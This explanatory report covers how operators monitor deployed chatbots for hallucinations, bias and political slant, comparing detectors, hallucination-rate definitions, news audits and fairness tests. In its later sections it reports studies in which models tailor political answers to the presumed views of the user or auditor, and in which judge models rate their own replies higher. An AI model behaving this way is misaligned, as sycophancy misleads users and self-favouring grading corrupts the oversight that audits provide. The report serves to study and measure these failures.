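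FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) are well-known tools that check long answers in this way against outside evidence. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model. That much work per sentence makes the method better suited to checking a sample of finished conversations than every reply as the chatbot writes it.

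Obeso and colleagues also tested how well such a checker works, using Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details. When they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, it found 729 (81 per cent), but it also flagged 16 per cent of the details they had left unchanged. On a separate sample of 50 details, a person who did their own web searches agreed with the model 84 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 71 to 92. Newer models may be more accurate.

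A checker also depends on the accuracy of its source. If the search step fetched last year's returns page, a checker that uses the same passages will accept the 60-day limit. The shop can avoid this by checking answers against the current policy, regardless of what the chatbot retrieved.

Checking claims one by one also misses omissions. In the invented test session, the document assistant said that an employee could claim £117 for a long drive. The figure was right and every claim in the reply would pass, but the reply left out the need for a manager's approval. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar problem in public chatbots, which can get the facts right but fail on context and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

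### Asking the same question several times

A model tends to repeat the same answer when it has learned a fact well, but its answers may vary when it hasn't. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, uses this difference to detect hallucinations. It has the model answer the same prompt several more times and measures how far the new answers support or contradict the reply the user received. It needs only the text of the replies, so it works on a model rented from another company.

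Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* in 2024. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the chatbot answers the question "When did your first shop open?" ten times. Five answers give 1987, three give 1978 and two give 1991. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 1.03 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had the same meaning it would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

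Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. "It opened in 1987" and "1987 was the year we opened" go in the same group, although they share few words. But "It opened in May 1987" implies "It opened in 1987" and not the reverse, so the software may separate them and report a disagreement, although the two answers are compatible.

An entropy of 0 shows that the answers agree, but they can all be wrong. If the search step fetches the old returns page every time, the chatbot will say 60 days all ten times. The same happens if the model learned a common misconception in training. High entropy can also be misleading. A customer who asks for present ideas for a six-year-old could get ten different suggestions, all of them good.

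The two methods also differ on rare errors, which SelfCheckGPT is more likely to catch. Suppose the chatbot says 30 days in 95 per cent of replies about gifts and 60 days in the other 5 per cent, and one customer has just been told 60. Of ten new answers, nine or ten will probably say 30. SelfCheckGPT compares them with the customer's reply and finds that nearly all of them contradict it. Semantic entropy measures only the spread of the new answers. Its score is 0 if all ten say 30 and 0.33 if one says 60, which is probably too low to trigger the shop's alarm.

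Both methods take a lot of compute to run on live traffic. Generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much compute as the original reply, and semantic entropy may then require comparing 45 pairs of answers in both directions.

Long answers are a further difficulty because one invention leads to others. A model that has made up a court case may then add a matching judge, date and ruling. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this in four small Qwen3 models, using web searches to identify false claims. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the one that started the run, which makes the later claims harder to detect by this measure. These follow-on claims were also nearly four times as common, 10,900 against 2,858. The ratio was six in the smallest model and about two in the largest,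 so it may be lower still in the much larger models behind most chatbots. A detector that catches only the first false claim is still useful, since a person who checks that claim will probably read the next few sentences as well.

### Reading the model's internal activations

While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and estimates whether the model is making something up. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

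score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and the function σ squeezes the total into that range. The calculation takes almost no time, so a probe can flag an invented name as soon as the model writes it.

Getting labelled examples to train the probe takes the most work. Obeso and colleagues had several open models write long, detailed answers about subjects such as biographies, court cases and scientific topics. Claude then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers gave every token in a detail the same label, but they also trained the probe to give a high score to at least one token in each false detail, because the error may be in only part of it. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

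The researchers measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false item a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe scored 0.87. A version that also makes small adjustments to the model scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. These adjustments can change the model's replies, but the researchers could prevent most of this with little loss of accuracy.

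An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When the researchers set the threshold so that the better probe flagged 10 per cent of the sound details, it caught 72 per cent of the false ones. If 50 of every 1,000 details are false, the probe will catch 36 of them and wrongly flag 95 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its flags will be right.

Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever the probe's score rose too high. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama normally attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping it often enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of its correct answers. The researchers conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for real products.

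A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't see its activations. It could instead pass the finished replies through an open model that has a probe. Among the five open models in the study, using a probe on another model's text typically lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04. But every probe did worse on text from larger models, probably because that text includes true facts that a small model hasn't learned. The result may therefore not hold for the largest commercial models.

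These probes are also poorly suited to the shop's main problem. They are meant to detect invented details, but many errors wrongly connect real things, such as an author and somebody else's book. The researchers also did not design them to detect replies that contradict a supplied document, and "60 days" is wrong only because it contradicts the shop's policy.

### How do the detectors compare?

Studies of detectors use different models, questions and settings, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same replies from four open models across 17 datasets. The table gives the AUC of five of these detectors on replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

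| Detector | Questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Use of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, testing for contradictions | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Probabilities of the words the model chose | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

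The probe did best in all four columns, but it had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on 60 per cent of each dataset and tested it on other items from the same dataset, while the other four detectors had no training. An organisation that bought a ready-made probe would be using it on data unlike its training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. However, their better probes, trained on both short and long answers, scored 0.90 and 0.91 on medical questions that were not in the training data.

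Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use activations, word probabilities or only text all averaged about 0.66. The average for activ ​ation-based detectors combines one that scored 0.75 with another that scored 0.57. The detectors also differed greatly in how much computation they needed. Methods that need several answers always used the most, and on ordinary questions the extra computation improved detection only a little.

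Semantic entropy's scores vary widely between tests. In the table, it scored 0.51 on answers from retrieved documents, barely better than guessing, but Obeso and colleagues measured 0.91 on short trivia questions with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.58 for checks modelled on SelfCheckGPT, compared with 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines 31 signals. Combining signals probably helps, since they miss different errors, but the 0.82 comes from the team that built the detector.

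The labels used to score detectors in these tests are uncertain. In OpenHalDet, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which replies were hallucinations, so a detector that caught an error the judge had missed would be marked wrong. The comparison also leaves out tools that check claims against a source, so it can't show whether they do better than probes or sampling.

A source checker is still the obvious choice for the shop, because only the shop's own pages establish its policy. A signal that takes little compute, such as word probabilities, could help pick out further conversations for people to read. The shop should test any detector on its own graded conversations before relying on it. Schirmer and colleagues found that a classifier caught nearly all harmful replies of the kind it was trained on, while a general-purpose classifier, tested on a different set, missed more than a fifth.

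### What does a "hallucination rate" count?

A hallucination rate depends on what goes below the line as well as what goes above it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent testing company, asks models to recall facts about fields such as law, health and business. Models can also decline to answer. The company defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + declined)

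This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, not how often its answers are false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong. The table compares it with two invented models.

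| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model | Invented tiny model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 40 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Declined or partly answered | 9 | 48 | 89 |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 12% | 12% | 1% |
| Incorrect, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 23% | 9% |
| Hallucination rate by the company's definition | 57% | 20% | 1% |

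Fable and the cautious model give the same number of false answers, but Fable's hallucination rate is almost three times as high because it knows more, which leaves fewer questions to get wrong or decline. The tiny model has the lowest rate but would be useless for most purposes. This can happen with real models. Artificial Analysis earlier listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

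In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. On a newer version of the test, from October, it reports 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. If both models got 75 per cent of questions right, the rates would apply to the other 25 per cent, so about 13 per cent of Astra's answers and 1 per cent of Argon's would be false.

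The measure is still useful to anyone who prefers no answer to a wrong one, provided they read it alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores the two separately on 3,000 questions and gives accuracy twice the weight in its overall index.

Other definitions give very different figures for the same models. Artificial Analysis put the rate for Astra at 51 per cent, and for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 92 per cent. OpenAI's test gave 4.2 per cent for Astra and 12.2 per cent for Sol. Astra had the lower rate in both tests, but comparing Artificial Analysis's figure for Astra with OpenAI's for Sol would suggest the opposite.

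OpenAI's published figure for Astra also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the company's announcement first gave 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent a few hours later, and 4.2 per cent again by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the way it is run, but a few points could be most of a 4.2 per cent rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that OpenAI's system card gives hardly any details of the test and omits even the number of questions.

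A hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per reply. If 1 per cent of a chatbot's claims are false and each reply contains 20 claims, about 18 per cent of replies will contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors are independent. If false claims come in runs, as Chakrabarti found, the same number will affect fewer replies.

### Errors in answers about the news

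The largest studies of assistants in public use have relied on people to find errors. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked each assistant the same 30 questions, all based on questions from audiences. Journalists judged 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the source doesn't contain).

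EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI replies it examined, and a problem of any size in 81 per cent. The 45 per cent is not a hallucination rate, because it includes sourcing and context problems. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31 per cent, and included replies that cited nothing. Inaccuracy affected 20 per cent and a lack of context 14 per cent. The inaccuracy figure is closest to what most people mean by hallucination, but it also counts outdated information.

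Gemini accounted for much of the total, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its replies, mainly because of its sourcing. The other three assistants ranged from 30 to 37 per cent. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent.

One of Gemini's replies shows how hard it would be for software to catch some of these errors. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini cited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A source checker should detect that mismatch. Gemini also presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as news. A checker that compared those statements with the segment would find them there and might well pass them.

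Replies about simple, stable facts had the fewest problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 per cent of those about the changing death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. The assistants refused to answer only 17 times across 3,113 questions, which included extra ones that individual broadcasters added.

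The study's design may have affected these results. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Ordinary users seldom ask for this, and it may have produced more sourcing errors. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences and want the assistants' developers regulated, but they knew their own coverage well enough to recognise when an assistant had misrepresented it.

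The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. The share of its replies with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent between the two rounds, which suggests improvement, but the researchers had also adapted the method. The BBC contributed at most 120 replies to the main results, from 30 common questions put to four assistants. With 120 replies, the 37 per cent figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

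All four companies have released newer models since then, and the EBU and BBC don't appear to have repeated the study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45 per cent figure. It also cited a survey in which 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news, up from about 7 per cent a year earlier.

Chatbots did better in other tests in 2026, although the questions were different. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that all the chatbots answered it correctly. *AI chatbots may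 be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A company that tests only its chatbot could therefore miss errors in another product that uses the same kind of model.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the most sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented old figures as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, their answers also changed over time.

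## How is bias detected in a live system?

Bias is harder to monitor than ordinary error because a single output rarely shows it. If the shop's chatbot refuses someone a voucher after a late delivery, only a comparison with other customers can reveal bias, and the shop may not know which customers to compare. It has names and addresses but no record of anyone's ethnicity, religion or disabilities, and European data protection law lets organisations process such details only on limited grounds.

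An operator can compare failure rates between groups of users, if it knows or can estimate which group each user belongs to. It can also replay real requests with one detail changed, such as the customer's name. To detect political slant, it can have a judge model grade replies on contested questions.

### Comparing groups

The simplest measure is the share of replies with a given fault in each group. A gap does not prove that the chatbot treats the groups differently, because they may ask different questions. Suppose, as before, that 12 per cent of refund disputes contain a policy error, compared with 3 per cent of other conversations. If refund disputes make up 30 per cent of one group's conversations and 10 per cent of everyone else's, policy errors will appear in 5.7 per cent of the first group's conversations and 3.9 per cent of the rest, even if the chatbot answers each question equally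 well whoever asks it. The overall gap still matters because the first group gets more wrong answers, but the shop should also compare the groups within each type of question to check whether the chatbot treats them differently.

More measures are available when a system makes decisions. Suppose the shop's policy grants a voucher if a parcel is more than three days late, and 1,000 customers in each of two groups ask for one. In group A, 500 qualify, but in group B only 200 do, because most of group B live near the warehouse. The chatbot makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups.

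| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying customers who get a voucher | 80% | 80% |
| Other customers who get a voucher | 10% | 10% |
| All customers who get a voucher | 45% | 24% |
| Vouchers that go to qualifying customers | 89% | 67% |
| Wrong decisions | 15% | 12% |

The chatbot satisfies equalised odds, which requires that customers who qualify have the same chance of a voucher in both groups, and that customers who don't qualify also have the same chance in both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires the same share of each group to get a voucher, and predictive parity, which requires the same share of each group's vouchers to go to people who qualify.

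A better chatbot would not remove the conflict unless it was perfect. Let b be the share of a group that qualifies, s the share of qualifying customers who get a voucher, and v the share of vouchers that go to qualifying customers. Then the share of other customers who wrongly get one is

b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × s

If b differs between the groups while s and v are the same, the result must differ too, unless nobody gets a voucher by mistake. Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relationship in 2016 while studying software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar theorem that year.

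The shop should choose its measure based on who gets hurt. Here, qualifying customers are hurt when they are refused, so the shop should compare the share of qualifying customers refused in each group. If the chatbot were screening for fraud, the main concern would be honest customers who come under suspicion. Demographic parity makes little sense for the vouchers because the policy justifies the difference between groups. It would make more sense if the courier recorded late parcels carelessly in some districts, since the shop then couldn't trust its record of who qualifies.

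### How many outputs does a comparison need?

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, using a test at the usual 5 per cent level, the number of graded outputs needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 4 per cent error rate from a 6 per cent rate takes about 1,860 conversations per group, and distinguishing 4 from 5 takes about 6,700. These figures assume that every conversation is graded correctly. The shop's judge catches 80 per cent of errors and correctly passes 97 per cent of sound conversations, so it would flag 6.1 per cent of conversations in one group and 7.6 per cent in the other, instead of 4 and 6. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 4,200 conversations per group.

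Smaller groups require much larger random samples. To collect 1,860 conversations from a group that makes up 2 per cent of traffic, the shop would need to sample about 93,000, which would take three months to grade at 1,000 a day.

Stratified sampling avoids most of the grading. The shop draws a separate sample of 1,860 conversations from each group, so it needs 3,720 grades in total. The small group has only 400 conversations a week, so collecting its sample takes nearly five weeks even if the shop grades every one. The shop can finish sooner by using the 7,000 random conversations it already grades each week as the comparison. Because that comparison sample is so large, about 1,150 conversations from the small group are enough, and collecting them takes just under three weeks (again assuming perfect grades). To estimate its overall failure rate, the shop then has to weight the results as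 it would for any targeted sample.

The judge may also be less accurate for one group. For example, customers in the small group may write in a second language, which could lower the judge's specificity for them from 97 to 95 per cent. The judge would then flag 7.9 per cent of their conversations and 6.0 per cent of everyone else's, even though the true rate is 3.9 per cent for both. People therefore need to grade some conversations from each group.

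Testing many groups causes false alarms, just as testing every day does. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the required sample from 1,860 to about 3,540 per group. Alternatively, the shop can treat any difference it finds as provisional and test it again on new conversations rather than the old ones, because the largest of 20 gaps is probably partly luck.

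### Should operators guess who belongs to a group?

Some operators estimate group membership from names or addresses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has done this to look for discrimination in loans for which lenders generally may not ask about race. Supporters argue that bias is likely to continue if nobody can measure it. But customers have not agreed to these estimates, which could leak or be used for marketing.

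The guesses are also poor for small groups. Suppose a name classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, both for the 2 per cent of customers who belong to a group and for everyone else. It will assign 6.8 per cent of customers to the group, but only 28 per cent of those will belong to it. A true gap of 2 percentage points would then appear as a gap of about 0.6, and the shop would need more than ten times as many grades to detect it.

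Asking customers which group they belong to is more respectful and more accurate than guessing, though those who answer may not be typical. An operator that does guess can at least keep the guesses out of customers' records and delete them once it has the group totals. Many questions about bias can be answered without knowing which group each customer belongs to.

### Replaying requests with one detail changed

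The shop can take last month's voucher requests and send each one to the chatbot twice, once from "Matthew" and once from "Mohammed". It doesn't need to know who the real customers were. Both versions contain the same request, so differences in what customers asked can't explain a difference in the replies.

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, applied this idea to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name between conversations. They studied "first-person fairness", meaning fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Earlier research had mostly looked at decisions about other people, such as job applicants.

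The researchers compared replies to the same request under names associated with different genders and with four racial or ethnic groups. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the differences reflected a harmful stereotype. They also used it to analyse patterns across millions of real requests and report only the trends, so they did not have to read private chats. The study covered 66 tasks and six models.

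OpenAI's own summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports no difference in overall quality between the groups, including in rates of hallucination. Harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1 per cent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 per cent in some subject areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed worst. Stereotypes were more common in open-ended tasks with long replies, and most common in "Write a story".

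The judge is the weakest part of the study. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90 per cent of the time on gender stereotypes but less often on racial ones. It also flagged fewer racial stereotypes, which may mean ChatGPT produced fewer or the judge missed more. Names are also a limited signal, because people reveal much about themselves in other ways. OpenAI has nevertheless added the method to its standard evaluations, so it can at least compare one model with the next.

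Later studies have changed other details. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied the age, gender and nationality of someone asking for advice. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues varied the dialect in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They found that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standardised American English, although nobody had told the models the speakers' race.

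### How much would any change alter the reply?

Models sometimes react to any change in the text, including a changed name. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) took 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, and switched the patient's gender. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant.

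The team then revisited an earlier study that had found medical models to be sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. This time it compared each change in gender or style with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the words. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about 6. The earlier evidence of bias therefore looks much weaker, though this doesn't show that the models are unbiased.

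The method can still find bias. When models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies, Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction. A simple count of changed answers would not show that direction. Suppose the chatbot's decision differs between Matthew and Mohammed in 80 of 1,000 voucher requests. If Matthew does better in 41 and Mohammed in 39, the names probably give neither man much of an advantage. If Matthew does better in 60, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

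The comparison with a paraphrase is particularly important for dialect, because rewriting a message in another dialect can change most of its words. The shop also has to change every clue consistently. If it changes the name at the top of a message but not in the email address, it is testing how the chatbot handles a contradiction.

### Which differences are unjustified?

A replay shows that a reply changed, but someone still has to decide whether it should have. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses a policy developed with subject experts to sort pairs of prompts into three kinds: those where the reply should be the same, those where it has to use the personal detail, and those where either is acceptable. For example, a decision on a voucher should be the same for everyone, while advice about which cancer screenings to book has to depend on the person's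 age and sex.

The disputes are mostly about the cases in between. ChatGPT's stories more often had female main characters when the user had a female-sounding name, and OpenAI concedes that some users might welcome such differences and others might not. Similarly, the shop's chatbot might write in simpler English to customers with foreign-sounding names. Some would find this helpful, but others who have spoken English all their lives would find it insulting. A reasonable rule for the shop is to adapt to what customers say they need rather than to what their names suggest. Other companies could defend a different rule, and their bias rates would not be comparable with the shop's, so an operator should publish its rule along with its rate.

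### Grading for political slant

The shop has little need to monitor for political slant, but the operator of a general chatbot needs to. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

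A judge model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 per cent lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

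OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most of those replies had nothing to do with politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 per cent of 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots. If the same share of ChatGPT's replies are political, up to about one in 390 political replies could show bias under OpenAI's estimate. But Zu's definition is broad enough to include asking how a government benefit works. If only 0.5 per cent of replies deal with contested questions, up to one in 50 of those could show bias.

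The total could also be large, since ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.01 per cent of that is 1.8 million. OpenAI doesn't report how many biased replies its grader misses in ordinary traffic, so the true rate could be higher than its estimate.

A grader that reads one reply at a time can also miss differences between replies. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. The grader checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

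On 1,350 pairs, the even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. However, Anthropic tested its own models with their usual system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and it notes that a system prompt can appreciably change the result.

### Why independent studies disagree

Independent researchers have reported results ranging from a strong slant to almost none, partly because they ask models for different things. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) describes a test by Convovo, a research and design studio, on nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms. The researchers told each model to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent.

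OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the API, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. That is a fair objection to treating the 97 per cent as what ChatGPT's users see. But Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, said simple prompts could get the consumer apps to make largely similar recommendations. Parikh also suspects the same leanings appear in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

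A model's answers also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from US opinion surveys, including the 500 that most divide the parties. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

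When asked who was probably putting the default question to them, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic, and 75 per cent of the time they picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure how much a model adjusts its answers to suit a presumed auditor. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the shift in its answers doesn't depend on that account. A conservative user may therefore get conservative answers from a model that looks left-wing in an audit.

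How much a system defers to the user depends on the topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) randomly assigned political identities to the users in 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems. All six adapted their answers to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Five of the six gave every user the same position on climate change and Nazism. An operator that monitors slant should therefore test each topic with several kinds of user and compare the replies with one another as well as with a standard.

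### An audit before the Swedish election

Ahead of Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026, outside researchers tested six models that were already on the market (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). They combined 107 policy proposals, such as an aviation tax, from popular online voting guides with 77 writing tasks based on real users' requests, and worded every request in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. This produced 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 texts in all. The researchers then compared the position expressed in each text with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

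Grok's texts differed most from the other models' on migration, crime and gender. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Moa Johansson, who sees more of Elon Musk's political values in Grok's texts and notes that Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own views. ChatGPT's model more often wrote neutral or ambivalent texts, and the other four resembled one another.

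All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction was necessary because eight parties form 28 pairs, so six models give 168 comparisons, of which about eight would look significant by chance. But it also makes a modest preference harder to detect. The models' agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because models trained on similar text are likely to share a slant.

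For the same reason, Grok's distance from the others doesn't prove that Grok is the biased one. The evidence for a slant of its own is that it differs on particular issues and its owner has described wanting such a change. The audit also sent single requests, without the conversation history a chatbot might draw on with a regular user.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, that chatbots are biased and unsuitable for political advice. The study asked several leading chatbots' models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. The studies covered different countries and models, but the method probably explains part of the contrast, because a model that has to agree or disagree can't write a balanced essay. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) also concludes that measured political bias depends on the instrument.

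Each of these results describes a model at one point in time. Tracking changes requires asking the same questions repeatedly, as a team at MIT did during the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to Fortune (2025), the team asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers.

### Does the judge have a bias of its own?

Judge models are trained on much the same text as the models they grade, so they may have the same stereotypes and political leanings. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists known biases of judges, including favouring longer answers, favouring their own outputs, and treating some social groups differently, such as women or people with HIV.

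*Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how much three judge models favoured their own replies when grading political even-handedness. Cohere's Command-A rated its own replies 12.9 percentage points higher than the other two judges did. The other two, one of them Gemini, showed almost no bias towards their own replies. An operator can't assume that its judge has so little bias, particularly if it grades its product with its own model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

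Anthropic checked its results with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92 per cent of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. This shows that the models are consistent with each other, but they would also agree if they shared a bias. Some of the human disagreement may be real disagreement about what is fair, which a judge model's single verdict doesn't show.

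An operator can test its judge the way it tests its chatbot. It takes conversations that people have already graded, changes only the customer's name or the political side, and checks whether the judge's grades change. For slant, the human graders should include people from across the political spectrum, and the operator should report each group's grades as well as the average. If conservatives find 10 per cent of replies slanted and liberals find 2 per cent, the average of 6 per cent does not show that they disagree.

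## What happens after a fault is found, and does monitoring make systems more reliable?

After an alarm, an operator has to check that the fault is real, find out how many people it affected, limit the harm and fix the cause. Testers can then look for related faults. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of six faults in its released products, and it began investigating all six because users complained. It fixed them between four days and five weeks after they appeared. Such cases can't show how much monitoring helps, because there is no unmonitored version of the same product to compare with.

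### From alarm to repair

Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks for a gift refund under the 60-day limit that the chatbot gave. An employee finds that answer in the log and confirms that the policy page that day allowed only 30 days. The search step had fetched the right page, so the false limit must have come from the model. The employee then asks the same question in 100 new conversations and gets the false limit in five of them.

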